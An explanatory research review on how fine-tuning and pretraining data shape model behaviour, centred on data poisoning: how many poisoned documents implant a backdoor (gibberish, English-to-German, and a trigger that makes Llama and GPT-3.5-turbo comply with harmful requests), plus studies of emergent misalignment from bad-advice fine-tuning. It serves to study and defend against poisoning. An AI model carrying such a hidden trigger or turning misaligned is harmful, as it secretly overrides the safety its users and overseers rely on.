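Training on a single text can also change what a model writes about unrelated subjects. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to write 1,320 test passages, each ending in one of 12 keywords that named colours, places, jobs or foods. One passage made the odd claim that people associate joy most often with the colour vermilion. The researchers inserted one passage at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, then asked the model to complete unrelated sentences. After training on the vermilion passage, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

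They measured this leakage with a priming score:

priming = average of [P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)]

The average is taken over sentences that share the passage's theme, here colours, but are otherwise unrelated to it. Sentences on other themes showed much less leakage. Because the score is a ratio, a high value can still mean a low probability. For example, a keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100.

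Of the properties tested, the probability that the model assigned to the passage's keyword before training best predicted leakage. There was substantial leakage when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

The total change needed is a more likely explanation for this threshold than the size of a single update, because the gradient hardly grows once a token is already unlikely. Raising a keyword's probability to 0.5 takes an increase in log-odds of about 4.6 if it starts at 0.01 and 9.2 if it starts at 0.0001. Training may produce part of the larger increase by making the word more likely in general, not just in that passage.

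Sun and colleagues reduced leakage by 50–95% with two methods, while the model still learned the passages. One method expands the text so that it leads up to the surprising word more gradually, and the other discards the largest changes to the weights. They repeated a passage in quick succession in their experiments, so leakage may differ in pretraining.

### Do the examples call up an existing behaviour?

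If fine-tuning mainly calls up existing behaviours, a model should need little training to learn behaviours it can already produce and much more to learn new ones. The results on style, mathematics and unknown facts fit this prediction. But the explanation can easily become circular if every behaviour that a model learns quickly counts as one it already had, because then no result could contradict it. A fair test requires measuring what the model can do before fine-tuning, as Gekhman and colleagues did by asking each question many times.

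Research on misalignment has tested behaviours in a similar way. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text described once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, then used the differences in the model's activations to find a small set of directions. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

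The second result is more convincing, because adding the directions shows that the original model could already produce such answers. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented the model from learning anything from that data. Both results come from one model.

Other evidence supports this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well-aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. Because a reward is a number and contains no misaligned text to copy, they suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

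Some findings don't fit a simple version of the explanation, in which a model adopts a general persona because that is the easiest way to learn the narrow task. If that were so, the broad change should appear early, but Schreiber and Goldstein usually saw it late. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial instructions and responses made from the same content did. The format of the examples therefore matters as well as their content.

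*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed what models read about AI during pretraining, by filtering some of it out or adding more favourable text. All the models still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because even a corpus without text about AI contains many examples of malicious behaviour by humans.

Clearer counter-evidence would be a model that learned a behaviour from a few hundred examples after careful tests had found no trace of it, or a model with random weights that learned as quickly as a pretrained one. The experiments on invented facts come closest. O'Neill and colleagues' models learned from 24 varied examples that the fictional metal Zorvathine melts in the cold, which they can't have learned earlier. But they had already learned about metals, melting and low temperatures, so the examples only had to add a new connection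 between them.

A backdoor can likewise combine an existing ability with a newly learned trigger. A model that already knows German only has to learn to switch to German when it sees the trigger. If this is right, a backdoor should take few poisoned examples when the model can already perform the planted behaviour, and many more when it would have to learn the behaviour too.

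## How many poisoned documents does it take to implant a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant one simple backdoor in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up a much smaller share of their data. The study appeared in October 2025 and was the largest on pretraining poisoning at the time. It is good evidence against the idea that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for every model or behaviour.

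### From a percentage to a count

The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues. They had tested poison rates from 0.1% down to 0.0001% in tenfold steps, and the backdoor clearly worked at 0.001% and above. In their corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% was a million poisoned tokens. If a backdoor requires a fixed percentage of the training data, a model trained on 260 billion tokens would need 2.6 million.

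Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

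Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, estimates that the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The poison rates for the largest and smallest models are then

13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

### Perplexity as a measure of success

Researchers can measure many planted behaviours, such as writing insecure code, only after fine-tuning. Gibberish is easier, because a model can produce it at any point in pretraining. At regular intervals, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger at the end, and calculated the perplexity of what the model wrote next. For a text of N tokens,

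perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token N)])

where each p is the probability of a token given the text before it. Perplexity is therefore the exponential of the average loss. An average loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, as if each token were a random choice among 20 equally likely ones. An average loss of 6.2 gives about 490.

Without the trigger, perplexity stayed between roughly 10 and 50, depending on the model. The study measures an attack's success by how much the trigger raises perplexity, and Anthropic regards a rise of more than 50 as clear degradation.

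An average rise is less informative than an attack success rate. An average rise of 500 could mean that every response became gibberish, or that one response in ten rose by 5,000 and the rest were normal. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of responses above a cut-off, which distinguishes the two cases.

A rise in perplexity can also have causes other than a backdoor. In the 600-million-parameter models, the trigger produced high perplexity very early in training, but this effect faded before the backdoor appeared. It occurred even in the runs with 100 poisoned documents, so it probably reflects how a barely trained model handles an unfamiliar string. The test also compared only the exact trigger with no trigger, so its results don't establish whether similar phrases would have set off the gibberish too.

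### Results for 100, 250 and 500 documents

With 100 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger did not rise substantially at any model size. With 250, it rose well past 50 at every size. The table gives approximate values from Anthropic's description of the curves for models trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. The document counts are the expected number of poisoned documents seen by that point in training.

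| Parameters | Poison rate | Training completed when the rise began | Poisoned documents seen by then | Later rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.0035% | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 0.0011% | 45% | 110 | 410–540 |
| 7 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the highest poison rate but the weakest backdoor, the opposite of what one would expect if the rate determined success. However, the heights are less reliable than the starting points, since another of Anthropic's charts shows the 2-billion-parameter model reaching only about 200 to 320.

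With 500 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes gave nearly the same results. Their perplexity began to climb after 20–25% of training, when they had seen 100 to 125 of the documents, and ended 355 to 460 points above normal.

These results show that the percentage of poisoned documents doesn't by itself determine whether an attack works. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 500 documents were enough, though they made up the same share of the training data as 23 documents would for the 600-million-parameter model, where even 100 failed.

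The experiments tested only three totals, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. In the larger models, perplexity was already rising by the time they had seen 150, which suggests that 150 might be enough for them. But no model was trained on a total of 150. In such a run, the documents would be further apart than in a run with 250, and the last ones would arrive near the end of training, when the learning rate is usually low.

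### Separating model size from corpus size

In the main comparison, the larger models also had larger corpora. A larger model's advantage in learning from few examples could cancel out the weakening effect of extra clean text. The required number of poisoned documents would then look constant even though both model size and corpus size mattered. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that if clean data has even a small dampening effect, their results imply that larger models are easier to poison.

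The runs with half and double the usual data separate the two factors, but only for the smaller models and over a fourfold range.

| Parameters | Corpus sizes compared | Poisoned documents seen when perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens | About 150–250 in all three |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens | About 100–200 in all three |

The required number of documents clearly did not grow in proportion to the corpus, or it would have quadrupled from the smallest corpus to the largest. The table also allows a rough comparison of model sizes on similar amounts of text, since the smaller model's largest corpus (24 billion tokens) is close to the larger model's smallest (20 billion). The larger model seems to have needed slightly fewer documents, though the ranges overlap.

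The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models provide some further evidence. By its 125th poisoned document, a model with 250 in its corpus has trained on twice as much clean text as a model with 500. Yet perplexity rose after almost the same number of poisoned documents in both cases. This comparison covers only a twofold difference in clean text, and the two models were also at different stages of training.

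None of this rules out slow growth in the number of poisoned documents needed as the corpus gets larger. Suppose the number is proportional to D^(1/4), where D is the size of the corpus. A fourfold increase in data would then raise it by a factor of 1.4, which could easily go unnoticed in a range as wide as 150 to 250. Going from 260 billion tokens to 10 trillion would raise it by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 38 if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus.

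Some summaries of the study go beyond its evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update for policymakers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), says some research shows that poisoning attacks need relatively few resources "regardless of model size". The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

### Switching from English to German

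A second set of pretraining experiments tested a different backdoor, in which a trigger switches the model from English to German. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because success is easy to judge and depends little on how capable the model is. They also considered it less trivial than producing gibberish, since the model has to keep writing sensible text.

The researchers used Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers have published copies saved throughout its training. They could therefore resume training from different points without doing a full run each time. The original training used 143,000 batches of 1,024 passages each.

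In one experiment, the researchers resumed training after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and fed the model batches made up entirely of poisoned passages. They used the same low learning rate each time, so that only the amount of earlier training differed. The backdoor was strong after four poisoned batches in all three cases. With the original learning rates, it took roughly the same number of poisoned batches, but the results were noisier at the earliest point.

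Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned passages, about 16 times as many as the 250 documents in the main experiment. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the behaviours and measures differ, but concentrating the poison in full batches probably explains part of the gap. All the passages in a batch contribute to a single gradient step, so the four batches updated the model's weights only four times.

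In other runs, Souly and colleagues varied how many passages in a poisoned batch were poisoned (the density) and how often poisoned batches occurred (the frequency).

- At a given density, the model needed the same number of poisoned passages whether the poisoned batches came often or rarely. Rarer batches only meant that it took more training steps to reach that number.
- At a higher density, the model needed more poisoned passages but slightly fewer steps.

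The first result supports the main finding, because making poisoned batches rarer also lowers the overall poison rate. The second shows that the number of poisoned documents alone doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of gradient steps containing poison also matters.

This matters less when poison is scattered at random through a large corpus. With batches of the size used for Pythia, 250 documents in 260 billion tokens would be about 500 steps apart on average, and nearly every one would be the only poisoned document in its batch. In the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion tokens, they would be about 23 steps apart. The success of 250 documents in both corpora is therefore also evidence that wide spacing does not prevent a backdoor from forming.

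The German backdoor weakened when training continued on clean text. After five poisoned batches at step 142,000, the researchers trained the model on clean data for the remaining 995 steps. The attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. After poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger also sometimes activated the backdoor. Clean training almost eliminated these mistakes, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident.

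The finished model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

### Poisoning during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They mixed different numbers of poisoned examples at random into 1,000 to 100,000 training examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, and the hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused when the request contained a phrase that only resembled it.

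The pattern was the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through the company's public service. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn harmful compliance. The researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

In a separate test, GPT-3.5-turbo was trained to answer in German after a trigger. Exceeding an 80% success rate took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poison rate needed therefore fell from 5–9% in the smallest data set to 0.05–0.09% in the largest. Because of the cost, most doses at the largest size were tested only once.

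The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. So a count such as 250 is specific to a training recipe. Adding clean data may not change it much, but a different learning rate could change it severalfold.

The position of the poison mattered too. In the Llama experiments, random mixing worked best.

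| Position of the poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Spread at random | Most effective |
| All at the end, constant learning rate | Effective with about 100 or more |
| All at the end, falling learning rate | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the beginning | Mostly ineffective |

When the poisoned examples came first, later training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero, however many poisoned examples there were. But the same amount of clean data had little effect when the poisoned examples were spread through it. The amount of clean training after the last poisoned example may therefore matter more than the total amount of clean training.

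Unexpectedly, twenty poisoned examples could implant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, when no clean training followed that could erase it. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation. They suspect that the earlier clean examples made the behaviour harder to learn, since poisoning at the end took fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000.

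Fine-tuning made Llama worse at ordinary tasks, but the poison doesn't seem to be the cause. On an easy science test of 100 questions, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% after fine-tuning with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, and to 50% after fine-tuning with no poisoned examples. The researchers attribute part of the decline to the training data, which had no multiple-choice questions, so the models often failed to answer with a letter.

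### Equations for the effect of clean data

An appendix to the study uses a computer to search many combinations of basic operations for simple formulas that match the measured success rates to within about one percentage point on average. In these formulas, k is the amount of poison and n is the total number of training examples.

| Experiment | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama, harmful requests | 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k) |
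| GPT-3.5-turbo, German | (2/n)^(0.9^k) |
| Pythia, German | 0.0047^(0.37^k) |

The Pythia formula doesn't contain n. Its k appears to be the number of fully poisoned batches, since k = 4 gives a success rate of 90%, in line with the experiment.

In the fine-tuning formulas, clean data has a small effect, mainly when there are barely enough poisoned examples. For Llama, 20 poisoned examples give a success rate of 61% when n is 1,000 and 49% when n is 100,000. With 50 poisoned examples, both figures are about 86%.

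To keep the success rate constant, k has to grow roughly as log(log n), which increases extremely slowly. According to the GPT-3.5-turbo formula, multiplying n by 100 raises the k needed for 80% success by only 17%.

The formulas are less reliable for absolute numbers. As printed, the one for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts that 32 to 37 poisoned examples reach the 80% mark, well below the 50 to 90 observed. Rounding may explain the gap, because replacing 0.9 with 0.94 gives 54 to 63. The Llama formula cannot exceed 86%, although one of the poisoned models complied with 96% of harmful requests. Souly and colleagues caution that many other functions would fit about as well, and that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. The formulas summarize the tested range reasonably well but are a poor basis for predicting results for corpora of trillions of tokens.

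### What the experiments leave untested

Gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to plant, because the model doesn't have to understand a request or produce a useful answer, and any random-looking output counts as success. Switching to German is harder, but it also requires no new ability. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and some evidence suggests that they can. In the fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), no model reliably learned a hidden harmful action from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, although the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the percentage.

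The researchers also placed the poison directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that standard filtering would remove more than 90% of the web pages carrying the study's test insertions. It also found that rewriting the text with a language model erased gibberish poison. Anthropic argues that accessing the training data is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need.

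Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor in pretrained models and did not put those models through realistic post-training. They tried a simplified form of post-training on the German backdoors, training the models against the planted behaviour with German questions answered in English. The backdoor's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo after 100 such examples and close to zero in Pythia after 2,000, whether or not Pythia had first received general instruction tuning.

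This test favoured the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to include such examples. More realistic tests have since had mixed results. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor could survive full post-training, but with 2,500 poisoned documents it appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

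## Why might the number of poisoned documents matter more than their share?

The most likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could hide a moderate effect of extra clean data. Neither explanation accounts for all the results, and no one has yet used theory to derive a constant poison count for a real language model. Some evidence also seems to conflict with a constant count, because models remember ordinary passages less well when the same number of copies appears in a larger corpus.

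### Clean text almost never contains the trigger

If some weights respond only to the trigger, training on clean text does not change them, however much of it there is. The one-weight model described earlier works this way.

Clean text may also have little effect because predictable text barely changes the weights. A model that already answers English questions in English almost every time learns very little from one more example.

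If this explanation is right, a backdoor should appear after about the same number of poisoned documents however much clean text surrounds them. Souly and colleagues found this over the range they tested. Their German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is a particularly good test because all the clean examples were English questions with English answers. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore added about 99,000 demonstrations of answering in English when the trigger was absent, yet the number of poisoned examples needed stayed in the same range.

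The researchers' experiments with Llama are a weaker test. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless instructions, and only this part grew when they enlarged the data set. The results show that adding harmless instructions doesn't weaken the backdoor much, but they don't show what would happen with a hundred times as many refusals.

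Two other predictions of the one-weight model fit the results less well. The first is that the number of exposures needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold should therefore have cut the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5-turbo needed from 90 to about 6, but it still needed 20. The one-weight model also implies that clean text can't weaken a finished backdoor, apart from weight decay. But the German backdoors in Pythia weakened during clean training, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the batches. One backdoor declined faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

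The trigger is only partly isolated from clean training, because its tokens pass through the same layers as all other text. Clean training gradually disturbs the weights the trigger relies on. The number of poisoned documents needed can still look constant if this damage is small compared with what the next poisoned document adds.

### Larger models learn more from each example

In the main pretraining experiments, the larger models also had larger corpora. Suppose that extra clean text makes a backdoor harder to learn and extra parameters make it easier:

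poison count needed ∝ D^a / N^b

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are unknown constants. With 20 tokens per parameter, D is proportional to N, so the count needed is proportional to N^(a − b). The count stays constant if a and b are equal, even if both are large.

This explanation holds only if larger models are easier to poison with the same data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 2% were poisoned, so the poisoned sets contained 25 to 100 poisoned examples. A language model then graded the undesirable behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards.

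The table shows how much this score rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, after allowing for differences between model families and poison rates.

| Behaviour taught | Trigger | Increase per unit of log parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | None | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Negative bias towards a politician | None, apart from the topic | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code | A particular year in the prompt | 0.024 | 0.129 |

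If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on harmful requests and 0.06 higher on insecure code. The trend was weakest for insecure code, the only behaviour with a conventional backdoor trigger, and there it could be due to chance. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger models seemed less susceptible, possibly because the smallest one was unusually easy to poison. Without that family, the trend was statistically significant for all three behaviours at the end of training.

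Bowen and colleagues suggest greater sample efficiency as one explanation, but note that fine-tuning may simply remove safety training more easily from larger models. That couldn't explain the gibberish backdoor, because Souly and colleagues planted it during pretraining, before any safety training. Earlier results were also mixed. Bowen and colleagues point out that when Wan and colleagues poisoned models during instruction tuning, an 11-billion-parameter model was no easier to steer towards a wrong label than a 3-billion-parameter one, and in a second attack it was more resistant.

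*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) examined rare groups instead of triggers. In 1,626 experiments across three datasets, the researchers flipped the labels of training examples from one subgroup at a time, such as internet comments that mention a particular religion, and measured the loss of accuracy on that subgroup. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in the subgroup by two to one, the loss was 89% greater in the largest models than in the smallest for census records, 45% greater for internet comments and 22% greater for photographs of celebrities.

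Their theoretical argument builds on Feldman's work on memorisation. If a model decides each subgroup's label using only that subgroup's examples, it will choose the most common label, so an attacker has to flip the labels of just over half of those examples, however large the rest of the data set is. By the same logic, a trigger that never occurs in clean text defines a subgroup with no clean members, so a few consistent poisoned examples are automatically the majority. This is a version of the isolation argument, in which larger models behave more like the idealised learner that treats each subgroup separately.

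Real models matched this picture only for some subgroups. In the comments data, flipping labels in one subgroup of 314 examples reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points in the smallest model and by 82 points in a larger one. For large subgroups, model size made almost no difference. The smallest subgroups were hard to poison, apparently because the models fitted the altered examples without applying the new label to the rest of the group.

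A trigger may avoid this last problem because it is easy to recognise. Gupta and colleagues suspect that poisoning does more damage when the input explicitly states the feature that defines a subgroup. For subgroups making up about 3% of the training data, the worst damage was around 80% in the census records, which list the defining features directly, compared with 35% for comments and 25% for photographs. A fixed trigger phrase is about as explicit as a feature can be. However, the study set the amount of poison in proportion to the subgroup's size, so it didn't test whether a constant number of poisoned examples works.

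Neither study varied the amount of clean data for a given attack, so neither tested whether the two effects cancel. The best evidence still comes from Souly and colleagues' smaller models, where a fourfold increase in data had no clear effect on the number of documents needed. The constant a is therefore probably small, so larger models would have little to offset.

The explanations give different predictions for models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have about 94 times the usual amount of data for its size. If a were 1/4, which the existing runs can't rule out, the number of documents needed would rise from 250 to nearly 800, whereas with a perfectly isolated trigger it would stay at 250.

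### The number of poisoned gradient steps

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Poisoned passages in the same batch tend to change the weights in much the same way, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels differences in the size of the gradient, so 500 passages in one batch may move the relevant weights only a little further than a few would. With several smaller changes, training can also recalculate the gradient after each one, which it can't do within a batch.

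When poisoned documents are scattered through a large corpus, nearly every one falls in a different training batch. The number of poisoned documents then roughly equals the number of training steps that include poison, so the count would be the natural measure of the dose. If the poisoned documents are concentrated in fewer batches, they affect fewer steps, and the same number of documents should have less effect.

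The experiments on Pythia partly support this. When each batch contained more poisoned passages, the attack required more of them in total, as the hypothesis predicts, but slightly fewer training steps. The extra passages in a batch therefore helped, but much less than they would have in separate batches.

The hypothesis explains why the number of documents is a better measure than their percentage, but not why the clean training steps between poisoned ones do so little to weaken the backdoor. Explaining the main result therefore also requires something like isolation. A direct test would spread the same 250 poisoned documents across 250, 50 or 10 batches of an otherwise identical corpus. Souly and colleagues leave the question to future work, and think the effect of packing many poisoned documents into a batch is unlikely to matter in realistic attacks.

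### Spare capacity

A backdoor can stay hidden in a model only if the model can learn the planted behaviour and still handle ordinary inputs correctly. Manoj and Blum (2021) formalise this in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* with a quantity called memorisation capacity. It is roughly the number of sets of inputs, all irrelevant to the real task, that a type of classifier can memorise while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

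A classifier that can only compare one number with a cut-off has no spare capacity if clean inputs cover that number's whole range, because any change to the cut-off that relabels triggered inputs also relabels some clean ones. Adding a second input that is always zero in clean data creates spare capacity. The classifier can give that input any weight without changing any clean prediction, so an attacker can use it as a trigger.

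Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, a successful backdoor attack exists if and only if the capacity available for triggered inputs is above zero. If the capacity is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once.

Large language models presumably have plenty of spare capacity. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence with *Hubble*, a suite of open models built for studying memorisation. They inserted about 80 million tokens of book passages, personal information and test questions into the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. They also trained three other models, each with only one of these kinds of text inserted. The first model remembered each kind about as well as the model given only that kind, so the inserted texts were evidently not competing for capacity.

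Capacity can explain why a model can learn a backdoor without harming its ordinary performance. It doesn't predict how many examples the model needs, since a model with room for a thousand backdoors might still need a million examples to learn one. It also suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed might not stay constant if a model of fixed size trained on so much text that it had little capacity left, because poisoned documents might then compete with clean ones for that capacity.

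### Learned features and weaker triggers

Seddik and Seddik (2026) give the most detailed mathematical account in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* They ask how strong a trigger must be to succeed at a given poison rate, and compare a model with fixed features to one that learns its features from the data.

In their model, clean inputs belong to two classes with average positions μ and −μ and the same random noise. The attacker takes a share π of the first class, moves each example a distance α in a direction v, and gives it the second class's label. The direction v is the trigger and α is its strength, which for an image would be how visible the added pattern is. (Since π is a share of one class, the poison rate over all the data is half as large.) A single artificial neuron then computes

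f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and assigns x to the first class if the result is positive. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the squared error. With fixed features, β is zero and the neuron is an ordinary linear classifier. With learned features, u points along the trigger direction, adjusted for the noise, so the squared term can act as a trigger detector.

The exponents depend on how many times α enters the calculation. In the linear model, a poisoned example lies a distance α along the trigger direction, and training gives that direction a weight proportional to πα. A triggered test input lies the same distance along it, so its score shifts in proportion to πα × α. In the other model, the relevant quantity is squared, so α appears twice as many times.

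| | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| How far a poisoned example stands out | α | α² |
| Weight training gives to this signal | Proportional to πα | Proportional to πα² |
| Shift in the score of a triggered input | Proportional to πα² | Proportional to πα⁴ |
| Strength needed for a given success rate | Proportional to π^(−1/2) | Proportional to π^(−1/4) |

These proportions hold when poison is rare and the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by order π², so rare poison barely affects the results of ordinary tests.

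Suppose the clean classifier is right 93% of the time, the attacker wants a 90% success rate, and strength is measured in standard deviations of the noise. At π = 1 in 10,000, the paper's formulas for rare poison give a required strength of about 251 with fixed features and 19 with learned ones. The advantage of learned features grows as the poison becomes rarer.

Setting u to the ideal direction is a simplification. When Seddik and Seddik also let training choose u, its overlap with that direction was between 64% and 95% of the maximum, and the attack worked almost as well as it could with the best direction. It matters that the representation adapts to the data, because a random, frozen direction would barely overlap with the trigger in a model with many dimensions.

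The image experiments give only limited support to the theory. Seddik and Seddik used three pairs of classes: handwritten 3s and 8s, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. They measured the average and variation of each pair, then drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian distributions with those properties. The required trigger strength closely followed the predicted exponents, but the points satisfied the theory's main assumption by construction, so the agreement mostly checks the algebra. The poisoned share, π, also ranged from 1% to 36%, far above the 0.00016% of the largest language model's data that 250 documents made up.

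They also compared a neural network trained with nearly frozen features to the same network with learned features. The network with learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poison rate tested. This is better evidence for the general claim, though it doesn't establish the exponents. In another comparison, on handwritten digits with π at 1% and a strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97% with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. Clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, although the theory predicts no difference. The model with learned features was a better classifier, which may explain part of the gap in attack success.

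### Why this doesn't explain a constant count

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed doesn't grow with the corpus. But their result implies that a fixed number of poisoned documents needs a stronger trigger as the corpus grows. If the corpus becomes 20 times larger and the poison count stays the same, the poisoned share π falls by a factor of 20. The trigger must then be √20, or about 4.5, times stronger with fixed features, and 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, times stronger with learned ones. In the numerical example, the required strengths rise to about 1,121 and 40, respectively.

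Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen the trigger for larger models. With trigger strength α held constant, the predicted success rate depends only on the poisoned share π, whichever exponent applies. An attacker facing a corpus 20 times larger would then need 20 times as many poisoned documents, or 5,000 instead of 250. Learned features reduce the number of poisoned documents needed, but for a fixed trigger the theory still predicts that the attack needs a constant percentage of the corpus.

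The explanation might still hold if larger models represented the same phrase more distinctly. An effective trigger strength about twice as large in the 13-billion-parameter model as in the 600-million-parameter one would cancel the dilution. Seddik and Seddik don't test this, and their model has no equivalent of growing model size.

Two assumptions prevent the theory from predicting a constant count. The first is that the neuron fits the whole distribution as well as possible, so only proportions matter, not the number of training steps. A language model is usually trained on each document only once or a few times, and its training stops far short of a perfect fit.

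The other is that clean inputs vary along the trigger direction, so every clean example contains a little of the trigger, positive or negative, and helps determine the trigger's weight. According to the formulas, the trigger strength required is proportional to the standard deviation of clean data in that direction, at least when the direction is one of the main axes of variation. (The paper's commentary describes the opposite relationship, which contradicts its own definition.) As this variation shrinks to zero, even a very weak trigger works at any poison rate. This limit is the isolated trigger again, which also works with fixed features, so isolation seems to explain better than feature learning why the percentage can fall so low.

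### Ordinary text fades in a larger corpus

The Hubble models show that a fixed number of examples can have different effects. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Both corpora contained the same inserted texts, which included book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

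For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model remembered the texts less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. This held for nearly all the tasks, including predicting book passages, recalling personal details and answering the inserted test questions. Bordt and colleagues had similarly found that more training text weakens the effect of leaked test questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce the risk of memorisation by diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus.

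Their comparison shows that a text needs more copies in the larger corpus to have the same effect, but it doesn't estimate how many more. If only the text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus mattered, it would need exactly five times as many. The comparison therefore doesn't fully support their claim that relative frequency determines the risk.

Forgetting probably explains much of the dilution. Sixteen copies are on average about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 31 billion apart in the larger one, so the model trained on the larger corpus has more time to forget each copy before the next. In another experiment, the 1-billion-parameter model didn't remember texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It remembered more when all the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training.

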